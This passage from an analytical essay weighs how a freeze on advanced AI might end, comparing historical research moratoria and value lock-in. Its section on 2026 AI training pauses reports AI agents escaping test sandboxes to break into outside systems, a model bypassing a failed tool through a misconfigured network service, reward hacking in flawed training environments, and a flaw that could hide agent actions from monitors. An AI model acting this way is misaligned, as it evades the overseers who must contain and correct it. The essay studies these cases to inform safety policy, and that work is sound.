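A freeze could also end too soon, which is just as serious a danger. A developer that pauses alone can do so only until its competitors catch up, and Bostrom notes that present leads are a few months at most. A treaty can last longer, but any member that suspects cheating may leave. If each of five powers has a 2 per cent chance of leaving each year, and one departure is enough to restart the race, the treaty has a 64 per cent chance of collapsing within ten years. A guardian that could physically stop a defector would largely remove this danger, but it would also remove the competition that might have ended a freeze that had lasted too long.

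Public impatience could pressure even a strong guardian's overseers. If the ban works, there are no disasters to remind people why they wanted it, while their relatives keep dying of diseases that a superintelligence might cure. Bostrom also warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another one when it would do more good.

An automatic expiry date creates a different problem, because it ends the freeze whether or not the technology is safe. Suppose the launch risk starts at 50 per cent and the freeze expires after 50 years. If safety research reduces the risk by 10 per cent a year, it will be about 0.3 per cent when the freeze ends. If the reduction is only 1 per cent a year, the risk will still be 30 per cent, and developers may go ahead anyway.

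Deadlines may also make decisions worse. The Harvard News Office (2008) reported a study in which Daniel Carpenter and two co-authors found that the FDA approved many drugs just before its deadlines. Carpenter and colleagues later found that these drugs had more safety problems after approval, including withdrawals and severe warnings. They suggest that officials cut short their final discussions of a drug's risks. A missed deadline is obvious and quickly penalized, while the harm from a poor decision is uncertain and may take years to appear. A deadline can therefore push officials to approve a drug when they would otherwise have had an incentive to wait.

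This evidence is disputed. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli corrected what they describe as clear errors in the data, accounted for factors the earlier work had left out, and found no robust or statistically significant link between time pressure and later safety problems. The link is therefore unproven, but still a reason for caution. Carpenter and his co-authors argued in the 2008 study, as quoted in Psychiatric Times, that relying more on staffing and less on deadlines would keep reviews just as efficient without the added risk. The overseers of a freeze could follow this advice by hiring enough reviewers and starting the safety assessment years before the expiry date.

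The earlier examples show how the two dangers compare. If all five powers must agree to lift the freeze and each has a 5 per cent chance of being a permanent opponent, the freeze has a 77 per cent chance of ending. If the launch that follows carries a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, humanity has about a 74 per cent chance of a full future. If the freeze instead expires after 50 years, and fast and slow safety progress are equally likely, the launch risk averages about 15 per cent, which leaves about an 85 per cent chance of a full future. Expiry is better on these numbers, even though half the time it allows a launch with a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe. But if a comfortable permanent freeze is worth half as much as a full future, the two rules are almost equally good.

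Making the expiry depend on a safety test would prevent the 30 per cent launch, but it would bring back the risk that nobody can ever pass the test.

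## How have real pauses in research ended?

The probabilities in those comparisons of vetoes and expiry dates are invented. But scientists, governments and companies have halted real research, and how those halts ended gives some idea of which worries are realistic. The halts have varied enormously in length. One AI company stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, while American research on giving psychedelic drugs to people took about 20 years to restart.

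### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA out of one organism and splice it into another, usually the bacterium *E. coli*. They called the product recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to insert into *E. coli* genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He postponed the experiment after colleagues pointed out that *E. coli* lives in people's intestines and might carry the genes out of the laboratory.

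In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not already have. The other joined DNA from tumour-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. The group asked for caution, but not deferral, in splicing ordinary animal genes into bacteria. The rest of genetics went on as before.

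The deferral would last until scientists understood the hazards better or had found ways to stop the molecules from spreading. To get this work done, Berg's group asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year. Nobody enforced the deferral, but researchers seem to have kept to it.

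The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 140 people came, mostly biologists, along with some lawyers and journalists. They disagreed about how dangerous the work was. James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the letter but now wanted to drop the moratorium without new rules. Most of them could accept matching the precautions to the suspected risk. Researchers could do the safest experiments on an open bench and would need sealed, low-pressure rooms for the riskiest. The biologist Sydney Brenner pressed for a second barrier, weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments stayed off limits, including those with DNA from the most dangerous pathogens.

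Graded containment therefore replaced the moratorium after seven months. The NIH took another 16 months to issue formal guidelines. Some people at Asilomar had expected the weakened bacteria within weeks, but Roy Curtiss's laboratory in Alabama took more than a year to produce a strain that the NIH would certify.

By then a second halt had begun. In the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the higher-risk experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A panel of residents heard months of testimony and recommended letting the work go ahead with some extra safeguards, and the council agreed in February 1977. This is a better example of public consent than Asilomar, where the participants were mostly deciding about their own field.

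The NIH began relaxing its rules at the end of the 1970s, partly because of an experiment that the original moratorium would have forbidden. Scientists working under strict containment put the DNA of a mouse virus into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria. The bacteria turned out to be far less infectious than the virus itself, and this result was the best evidence that a ban on all such work was unnecessary.

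The rules did hinder some research. In 1978, Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard flew to Porton Down, a British military laboratory, because they needed the highest level of containment to try to copy the human insulin gene. The rat gene had contaminated their samples, and they copied that instead. But another team avoided the restrictions by building the human gene chemically, and insulin made by bacteria went on sale in the early 1980s. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that researchers had since done countless recombinant DNA experiments without a reported incident. That could be because the containment worked or because the danger was never large, and the mouse experiment favours the second explanation.

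Asilomar's organisers left biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet biologists attended while their government was setting up a secret programme to apply the same methods to weapons. The moratorium worked among scientists who published their results and wanted their colleagues' respect. Such scientists are much easier to restrain than Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

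### The pauses on gain-of-function research

The gain-of-function research that worries people makes a pathogen more dangerous or more contagious in order to study it. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin created versions of H5N1 bird flu that could pass between ferrets through the air. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause to give governments time to discuss the work. The pause lasted a year, until the researchers ended it themselves in January 2013. They said scientists could resume in countries that had settled their rules, which the United States had not yet done.

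The longer halt came after accidents at US government laboratories in 2014, including one in which dozens of staff may have been exposed to live anthrax. That October, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible among mammals through the air. It also asked researchers with other funding to stop voluntarily. The pause was to last until the government completed a review and adopted a new policy. It initially affected 21 projects, but the NIH later let ten resume, including animal studies of MERS that researchers needed for testing treatments.

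An existing panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, led the review. It commissioned a risk-benefit analysis of more than 1,000 pages and a paper on ethics, and the National Academies held two public meetings. The board reported in May 2016 that only a small subset of gain-of-function studies needed extra oversight. The White House issued guidance in January 2017. The Department of Health and Human Services adopted its own framework on 19 December 2017, and the NIH lifted the pause the same day.

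The pause lasted 38 months. The advisers finished after 19, and officials spent the other 19 turning the advice into a policy. This is some evidence that a pause can outlast the scientific question that justified it, even when there is a review body and an exit condition, and no one obviously opposes ending it.

Under the 2017 framework, a panel of officials reviewed any project likely to create an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. They applied eight criteria, including whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question. Few projects reached the panel. When *Science* reported in 2019 that the department had approved work by Kawaoka and Fouchier, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Tom Inglesby objected that the department had not published the reviewers' names or reasoning.

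The dispute continued after the pause ended. In May 2024, the White House announced a broader policy that would take effect a year later. On 5 May 2025, the day before that policy was due to start, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" and to replace the policy within 120 days. The NIH then told researchers to suspend dozens of projects, some of them on tuberculosis. The deadline passed that September without a new policy, but this did not end the suspension, because the order kept it in place until the new policy was complete.

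### Psychedelic drugs and edited embryos

When these two restrictions began, no body had the job of ending them. In the 1950s and 1960s, psychiatrists gave LSD to tens of thousands of patients. The US Controlled Substances Act of 1970 then placed LSD and psilocybin, the active ingredient of "magic mushrooms", in Schedule I, the category for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use.

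Research on psychedelics remained legal with special permission. But the main manufacturer had already withdrawn its supply of LSD, funders lost interest, and human studies had almost stopped by the late 1970s. In 1990, Rick Strassman, a psychiatrist at the University of New Mexico, began giving volunteers a related drug, DMT, after applying for permission for about two years. Larger studies followed in the 2000s, while the drugs were still in Schedule I.

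A drug needs an accepted medical use to leave Schedule I. Establishing one normally requires large trials, which Schedule I made expensive and unattractive to funders. The neuroscientist David Nutt and two colleagues argued in 2013 that such laws had held back brain research and new treatments. The size of the loss is uncertain. Psilocybin has relieved depression in several trials, but in 2024 the FDA declined to approve MDMA, another Schedule I drug, as a treatment for trauma and asked for another trial.

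Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm in a way that any resulting child can pass on. In December 2015, an international summit in Washington concluded that it would be irresponsible to try this in a pregnancy until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society had reached broad agreement. Nobody had the job of deciding when either condition was met. In 2018, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genomes he had edited when they were embryos. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

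The scandal led to more precise proposals. In 2019, a group of scientists and ethicists that included Berg called in *Nature* for a global moratorium of fixed length, perhaps five years, after which each country could decide for itself. In 2020, an international commission described how the first uses could be introduced in stages, starting with couples who had little or no other chance of a healthy biological child, and recommended a scientific panel to assess the evidence. No country has allowed these uses. In 2025, three professional bodies in cell and gene therapy called for a moratorium of another ten years.

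Since December 2015, an annual US spending law has barred the FDA from considering any application for a trial with edited embryos. This blocks both the trials and the review that could find one safe enough to proceed. The ban expires each year unless Congress renews it, and Congress has kept renewing it. A freeze that needs regular renewal can evidently last a long time if nobody powerful wants it to end.

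### Did Japan give up the gun?

Japan's abandonment of guns is the most famous example of a society giving up a dangerous technology, and also the most doubtful. Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using them in very large numbers. Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, argued in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that the country then went back to the sword for more than two centuries. The Tokugawa shoguns, who took power in 1603, restricted gunmaking to licensed workshops and gradually ordered fewer weapons. Perrin also gave cultural reasons, such as the samurai's dislike of a weapon that let a peasant kill a trained swordsman.

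Historians of Japan have objected to most of this. David Howell's article *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) describes a countryside full of guns, which farmers used against the boar and deer that ate their crops. Regional lords also kept arsenals, and schools still taught gunnery. The simpler explanation is that the shoguns controlled firearms but never renounced them, and that production fell because Japan had no major war for more than 200 years after 1638, so armies had little reason to buy new guns.

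Japanese guns changed very little over the period, while European ones improved enormously. Britain's defeat of China in the First Opium War alarmed Japanese officials in the early 1840s, and in 1853 American warships arrived to demand that Japan open its ports. Japan's rulers then bought and copied modern weapons as fast as they could. If this was a freeze, it had no set condition for ending, and it ended because of foreign pressure.

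### The AI training pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing AI agents for hacking ability when they escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever the models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed the affected jobs one by one and restarted those that could meet stricter controls.

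OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer to gather more evidence that its models behaved as intended. OpenAI gave safety research priority in moving to the newly secured systems. This partly avoided the problem of a pause stopping the work needed to end it.

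OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large run restarted on 28 August, after new safety and security requirements were in place, while some smaller experiments stayed on hold. It also describes tests of the company's new model, Astra, on very hard hacking tasks with tempting security systems nearby. An earlier model tried to get into those systems in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. But neither post gives a pass mark a model had to reach before the run could restart, so outsiders could not have predicted the date or checked the decision.

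OpenAI wrote that the work brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that the new monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

Models from Anthropic, which makes Claude, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests that an outside company had set up wrongly. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model trains, for several weeks while it built a classifier to detect attempts to escape. By 31 August most of the training had resumed, but some environments remained closed pending human review and others pending a better version of the classifier.

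Anthropic had learned more from a quieter freeze in April, when it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month. Staff flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use for faults, including some that let a model earn rewards by cheating, and readmitted them only after repairs. To study the effects of such faults, the company later trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems much more than Anthropic's ordinary models did. So the freeze probably removed a real danger, though it did not remove all of it, because reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

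OpenAI's second pause followed an incident on 20 September. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that a research model had to identify the author of a blog post. When its search tool failed, the model found a badly configured network service and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. Monitors noticed within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown did not work, and staff cancelled the run by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI halted training of its most capable models. According to the Associated Press, the company said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place.

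OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, but did not explain how it had become confident enough to do so until *Securing our frontier model training environment* appeared on 23 October. Teams of AI agents had attacked OpenAI's defences and found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the live internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that none of the routes was both trivial to exploit and hidden from its monitors. OpenAI fixed the flaws, but it will not resume training the model that caused the incident.

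There was little independent confirmation of OpenAI's fixes. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

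The short, general pause in September also left behind a narrower restriction, with no end date and no agreed test for lifting it. OpenAI now trains its frontier models on a stored copy of web material, without live internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that this will last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", and that the company has not described those safeguards.

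By December 2026, OpenAI had replaced the pauses with regular checks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. An internal advisory group may examine the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. OpenAI held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, under its new standards. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the next, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, and that some staff at both companies were discussing whether to stop training more advanced models. Neither company had announced a general halt.

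Anthropic was in the middle of another delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company had moved the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, though no incident had prompted it, and had promised to wait longer if safety progress was unsatisfactory. Anthropic used the time to fix more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. Both complaints are fair, and the second also applies to OpenAI's pauses.

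These halts were short partly because the companies never intended a long one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and wants to slow it instead. Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. If he is right, the pauses of 2026 ended quickly because repairing a network, which the companies could do in 11 days, is a much easier problem than learning how to align a superintelligence.

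### Did a review body make pauses shorter?

The table compares the main cases. It leaves out Japan, where there may have been no pause, and the US suspension of 2025, which started under a different kind of order.

| Pause | Condition for ending it | Who judged it | What came next | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Better knowledge of the hazards, or ways to contain them | The Asilomar meeting, then the NIH | Graded containment | 7 months |
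| Bird flu experiments, 2012 | A 60-day term | The researchers | National rules, where they existed | 12 months |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | A new federal policy | An advisory board and two government bodies | Review of each risky project | 38 months |
| Psychedelics, 1970 | An accepted medical use | No body with a duty to review the halt | Studies approved one at a time | About 20 years |
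| Heritable genome editing, 2015 | Safety and broad agreement | Nobody | Nothing yet | More than 10 years |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Stronger safeguards and evidence of alignment | OpenAI | Stricter isolation and monitoring | 2 weeks, longer for some runs |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Working safeguards | Anthropic | A new classifier and manual review | Several weeks, longer for some environments |
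| OpenAI, September 2026 | Confidence in added safeguards | OpenAI | Training without the live internet | 11 days |

Among the first five pauses, the two with a review body and a graded substitute lasted 7 and 38 months. The other three lasted 12 months, about 20 years and more than 10 years. Pauses with a review body tended to be shorter, as expected, but the evidence is weak. If review bodies made no difference, a pattern at least this favourable would occur by chance one time in five, because it appears in two of the ten equally likely ways to assign review bodies to two of the five pauses. If the bird flu pause counts as having reviewers, because governments and the World Health Organization did discuss it, the figure falls to one in ten.

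The company pauses were the shortest of all, though no outside body judged any of them. As with the recombinant DNA moratorium, the people who stopped the work badly wanted to start it again. Berg's group had experiments waiting, and the AI companies had rivals a few months behind. Nobody with comparable influence was waiting to give patients LSD in 1975 or to implant edited embryos in 2016. People who want to resume also have a reason to set up a review body and devise a safer substitute, so the review may result from the pressure to end a pause as much as it causes the pause to end. The genome editing case supports this reading, because the commission supplied a graded route and a design for a panel, and no government adopted them.

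Replacing a pause with graded restrictions seems to matter more than having a review body. In every case in the table where work resumed, it did so under new conditions, usually with the riskiest part still off limits. In none of these cases did an authority first establish that the whole field was safe.

There are too few cases to support many more conclusions, and they are not a fair sample. Asilomar is famous because it went well. Lists of pauses are much less likely to include those that ended in a week without an announcement, or research that scientists quietly abandoned for good. The starting dates are also debatable, since psychedelic research was already declining before 1970 and most countries had never allowed heritable editing.

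None of the authorities involved could stop everybody. Gilbert took his experiment to England, He Jiankui edited embryos despite the international consensus, and the US funding pause did not bind laboratories with other funding. These gaps in enforcement were dangerous, but they also let people outside the halt show what the research could do, and they put pressure on those inside to decide. Even Tokugawa Japan, the most closed of these cases, could not stop foreigners from improving their guns. A guardian that enforced its ban everywhere would leave nobody outside the halt to demonstrate the research or create that pressure.

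## Does a long freeze lock in today's values?

In addition to freezing research, a guardian whose ban applied to everyone might keep today's moral opinions and governments in place long after people would otherwise have replaced them. The result would be value lock-in, in which one set of values or institutions is so entrenched that nothing is ever likely to replace it.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines lock-in as a narrowing of the many different values that powerful people and institutions might end up with. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller range and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. This definition applies even if they remain able to change course. For example, a ruler might be able to allow elections but never want to. A freeze could therefore lock in values without forbidding any opinions, if it removed whatever would have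 changed people's minds.

Lock-in can also be useful. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that people might want to protect basic human rights permanently, and that a civilisation may need some stability to keep bad values out forever. But nobody knows which of today's values are mistakes. In 1750, the European colonial powers accepted slavery, and a guardian built then to protect the existing order would have protected slavery too.

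### How could an AI keep its goals for a million years?

Past regimes have fallen to foreign armies, rebellions, new technologies and the deaths of their leaders. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could protect an institution from all of these:

1. The founders store their goals in an AI that understands them. Nobody can ask the authors of the Bible about a dilemma that a new technology creates, but people could put new questions to a stored mind.
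2. They keep many copies in different places and correct errors by majority vote. If each copy independently has a 1 per cent chance of an error in a particular digit, the majority of three copies is wrong 0.03 per cent of the time, and the majority of five is wrong 0.001 per cent of the time.
3. Loyal AI systems replace the soldiers, police and officials whose disobedience makes a coup possible.
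4. Fresh copies of the original AI check that the working systems haven't drifted from their goals as they learn.
5. The institution uses its military and economic dominance to stop anyone else from becoming strong enough to challenge it.

Keeping the AI's values from drifting is the least certain part. An AI has to keep learning to act competently, and if its values are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as they are in humans, new knowledge might change them. Finnveden and colleagues know of no convincing objection to the possibility of complete stability, but they can't rule out every source of drift. They argue only that such an institution is feasible, and mostly leave aside how likely anyone is to build one.

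The argument assumes that people can solve a fairly easy version of AI alignment. The AI doesn't need to be cleverer than a person, and its designers can use slow and expensive safety methods because the institution bans any competitor that would overtake it. Goertzel's Nanny would have a similar advantage. The conditions that would make a guardian easier to build would also make a lock-in easier to maintain, which is awkward for a guardian's supporters.

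A broad freeze would also help an institution keep its goals stable, because new inventions and ideas force it to decide how its old goals apply, and each decision could change them. An institution that feared such change enough could halt technology and even philosophy. Finnveden and colleagues are most confident that a civilisation could stay stable for millions of years if it remained on Earth, because it could then stagnate completely.

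Will MacAskill extends the argument in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought. He is less interested in whether a particular regime survives than in whether events this century will permanently affect how good the future is. For instance, if the United States rather than China came to dominate the world after superintelligence, its government might change greatly over time, but the future might still differ from one China had dominated. He expects uncertainty about the value of the future, measured as variance, to fall by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than extinction or an AI takeover.

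Some of those causes depend on technologies that a freeze might delay. People might design AI systems, or even children, to share their opinions, or they might edit their own minds so that no evidence could change a belief. But a guardian could also hasten other causes. The Nanny would keep the present generation alive because it has a duty to abolish involuntary death, and MacAskill suggests that moral progress may partly depend on new people replacing old ones. After 200 years of the Nanny's medicine, many voters and perhaps most leaders could be people who were adults when it began.

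The size of this effect is uncertain. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would hold power for only four more years if nobody aged. Most dictators presumably lose power for reasons other than aging, but a guardian that prevented wars would remove one of those reasons too.

### What could a freeze fix by accident?

The guardian's own goals are the values a long freeze seems most likely to lock in. Goertzel's only answer to the possibility of finding a fatal flaw after launch was "Oops", and that flaw could be moral as well as technical. For example, his Nanny has orders to end shortages of things useful to humans, but no orders about animals. If people decided a century later that animal suffering mattered enormously, the Nanny would have no goal of reducing it.

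The Nanny's openness to correction would help if it had misunderstood its designers, but not if the designers themselves were wrong. Goertzel also advises learning how the Nanny behaves in practice before giving it too much power. A trial would probably expose some technical faults, but it could not reveal moral mistakes that nobody yet recognises.

A freeze could also fix the distribution of power at the moment it starts. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* aims to avoid a charter that names the United States and China. Such a charter might keep both countries important even if very few people lived there, as if an old treaty still gave the Vatican great power today. This could happen without the founders intending it, since they might name the two countries simply because they needed both countries' consent.

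Something similar has happened at the United Nations. Its 1945 charter still lists "the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics" among the five permanent members of the Security Council. Russia took over the Soviet seat, but no permanent seats have been added or removed, because any amendment to the charter needs the consent of all five members. India, now the world's most populous country, has no permanent seat.

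The night-watchman author is encouraged by the US Constitution, whose framers compromised over the slave trade and the representation of states in order to form a union. Those compromises also show how a founding bargain can protect an injustice or an imbalance. The framers barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and ruled out amending that clause any earlier. Congress banned the imports as soon as the date arrived. The framers also gave every state an equal vote in the Senate, but that clause has no expiry date, and no state can lose its equal vote without its own consent. A guardian's charter may need similar concessions, such as the exception for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan that the author reluctantly considers. Giving those concessions an expiry date would at least limit the harm.

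The judgement of what counts as dangerous could last even longer, because the freeze would shape the people who make that judgement. Officials who had spent their lives preventing research would probably see danger in work that their grandparents had considered an opportunity. They would train their successors to see it too, so disagreement could become rare without anyone suppressing it.

The definition of danger could also spread from machines to ideas. MacAskill lists "highly persuasive new ideologies" among the developments that might upset the balance of power after an intelligence explosion. One reader of the night-watchman proposal worries about AI-assisted propaganda, but adds that a guardian that tried to separate legitimate from illegitimate influence might cause lock-in if it drew the line slightly wrong. Slave owners considered antislavery writing dangerous propaganda, and a guardian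 that shared their view might have suppressed it.

### Could a guardian prevent lock-in instead?

The opposing argument is that lock-in is likely without a guardian. MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion to make a country or alliance with a small lead far stronger than all the others. Its leaders would have the technology to stay in power indefinitely and a strong reason to use it, since any rival might do the same to them. A guardian that arrived first could prevent this by blocking conquest and AI-enforced dictatorship.

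The guardian could also stop anyone from claiming space too early. MacAskill calculates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. If star systems were easy to defend, whoever arrived first could keep them forever, so a race lasting a few years could settle who owned almost everything.

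The night-watchman author imagines that in 1700 England had given the other great powers parts of Canada in exchange for the whole galaxy outside the Earth. People today would reject such a treaty, because its signatories did not speak for later generations and had no idea what they were giving away. One reader replies that everyone would ignore it, much as most of the world ignored the Treaty of Tordesillas, in which Spain and Portugal divided the lands outside Europe between them. That is a good reply about claims on paper, but a claim would be much harder to ignore if the owner's machines were already there and could defend it.

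Finnveden and colleagues add a more general reason to expect lock-in. If there is a fixed chance each year that society enters a state it will never leave, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. Suppose the yearly chance of locking in bad values is 0.5 per cent without a guardian and 0.05 per cent with one, but that there is also a chance g that the guardian locks them in from the start. Over 200 years, the chance of a bad lock-in is 63 per cent without the guardian. With it, the chance is

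1 − (1 − g)e^(−0.1)

If g is 10 per cent, this comes to 19 per cent, so the guardian is much better. It remains better until g reaches about 59 per cent. If both yearly chances were five times lower, the break-even value of g would be only about 16 per cent. These inputs are invented, but they show that supporters have to believe the danger of lock-in without a guardian outweighs the danger that the guardian itself causes lock-in.

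### Time for a long reflection

If a guardian did keep the future open, people could use the time to decide what kind of future they wanted. In Ord's strategy for humanity, quoted in the forum post *What is existential security?*, humanity first makes existential risk low and keeps it low, then goes through a long reflection, and only afterwards sets out to achieve its potential. During the reflection, people would work out which future was best before taking steps they could not reverse.

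*'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* (Hanson, 2021) quotes a summary in which Ord suggests a long reflection of "centuries (or more)" and MacAskill suggests perhaps a million years. Ord later wrote that thousands of years would be ideal. Even that delay would lose almost nothing, based on his estimate of how slowly galaxies move out of reach.

Ord gave this figure in a reply to Wei Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction*, a forum post that proposes a different name and a more pessimistic diagnosis. Dai, a computer scientist, thinks that time to think is not enough, because people have no workable moral theory, are bad at philosophy without realising it, and care about status far more than they admit. He hopes that humanity has somehow made progress on such problems over a very long period and might continue to do so if nobody gains the power to stop that progress permanently.

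Ord largely agrees. He describes the long reflection as a continuation of the messy progress that philosophy, politics, religion and civil society have made over three thousand years. He doubts that it should have a formal structure, because a formal process might get stuck. A guardian that only kept the peace would fit this description much better than one that decided when people had become wise enough.

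Ord would deal with immediate dangers before humanity takes time to reflect. Dai believes instead that humanity will be secure only once it has mostly corrected itself, because flawed people might steer that correction in a bad direction or end it early through overconfidence. His worry applies strongly to a guardian, since flawed people would have to write its goals before the correction had begun.

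Ord also intended the long reflection to happen before anyone built a superintelligence, so that people could put off that risk until they understood it. The night watchman is itself a superintelligence, so using it to protect a long reflection would mean first taking one of the main risks the reflection was meant to postpone.

### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the whole idea is a mistake. The forum discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* quotes his main argument, that many small, separate choices add up within a few decades to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. He argues that governments would need far more control to prevent such changes for centuries than to prevent nuclear war or a pandemic. He says that coordination this strong would deserve the name "world government".

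Hanson argues that the reflection would change the values it was supposed to examine. People would get used to a static world of discussion, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending this regime required a strong consensus, any small group could block the decision, and the regime might last forever.

Ord calls this a straw man, because neither he nor MacAskill has proposed banning all new technology until the reflection is over. They would delay only radical steps, such as building a superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy. This answers much of the objection about world government, but the gradual changes that Hanson describes would continue and could alter people's values before the reflection was complete. Preventing those changes would require a broader ban, which would need the government that Hanson fears.

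The line would be hard to draw for life extension, for example. A commenter in the discussion doubts that any society would fund research on Alzheimer's disease while forbidding, for thousands of years, anything that let people live past 120. Yet a world without aging would be very hard to reverse. Goertzel's Nanny could not leave the question open for reflection, because abolishing involuntary death is one of its goals.

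Other commenters accept that a long reflection might be dystopian but think the alternatives are worse, such as AI destroying humanity or economic competition reshaping minds until they cared about nothing that people value now. Another points out that most of human history was extremely static compared with the past two centuries, so people may adapt quite well to a static world. This suggests they could be happy, but it also strengthens Hanson's point about permanence, because contented people would have little reason to end the arrangement.

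A world government could also slow moral change by reducing variety. MacAskill notes that any institution covering the whole world would face no pressure from outside competitors. A reader commenting on Dai's post attributes moral progress largely to ideas spreading among many people with different blind spots, who can point out one another's errors. If every country followed the same rules, people would have fewer examples of better alternatives. A guardian with a small remit could leave countries free to differ, but it would gradually remove that freedom if it widened its list of dangers.

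### What would enforcement leave behind?

Even a guardian with a limited purpose would need broad powers. One reader of the night-watchman proposal says the guardian would have to limit access to space, monitor AI training, hold a credible monopoly on violence, and watch people closely enough to prevent surprise attacks. The reader finds this "alarmingly close to global authoritarianism" and would prefer to speed up defensive technology.

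According to Finnveden and colleagues, a dominant institution that was to stay in power for millions of years would have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, building an institution as strong as itself, and leaving its territory to settle space. The night watchman would have almost exactly the same duties. A dictator could use its equipment just as well, so it matters a great deal who could change its instructions.

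Surveillance would be the easiest part of the apparatus to misuse. One commenter on the night-watchman post suggests a force whose only duty is to look for self-replicating weapons. Unlike human inspectors, who can't forget what else they see, an AI inspector could delete everything except its report on the weapons. Another commenter replies that nobody would trust a promise to search only for bioweapons, and that once people had accepted the searches, governments would be tempted to use them for other purposes. Deleting the records would protect people only while the government kept the rule, and a later government might drop it.

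A temporary apparatus could also become permanent in stages. MacAskill (2025) calls this "lock-in escape velocity" in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*. In his example, the leaders of a world government secure their power for ten years and use that time to secure it for another 20, then another 40, and so on.

Whether leaders can keep power forever depends on how quickly their position improves. Suppose they have a 10 per cent chance of losing power in the first stage, which lasts ten years. If that chance halves at every later stage, they have an 81 per cent chance of keeping power forever. If it stays at 10 per cent while each stage lasts twice as long as the last, they have a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten stages, or over 10,000 years, but they will eventually fall. An emergency ban could keep leaders in power for the first ten years. Surveillance of everyone and police who never disobeyed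 could then strengthen their position.

Having several guardians instead of one would make this harder. The first reader suggests giving each its own territory, so that people could move to the one whose rules they preferred. Some guardians would probably permit dangerous AI or let settlers slip into space, which the reader sees as an advantage. Someone who wanted a guardian to stop engineered plagues would disagree, because a plague released in one lax territory could spread everywhere.

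### Does moral progress need new technology?

A freeze would do less moral harm if people's values could improve without new inventions. History offers support for both sides.

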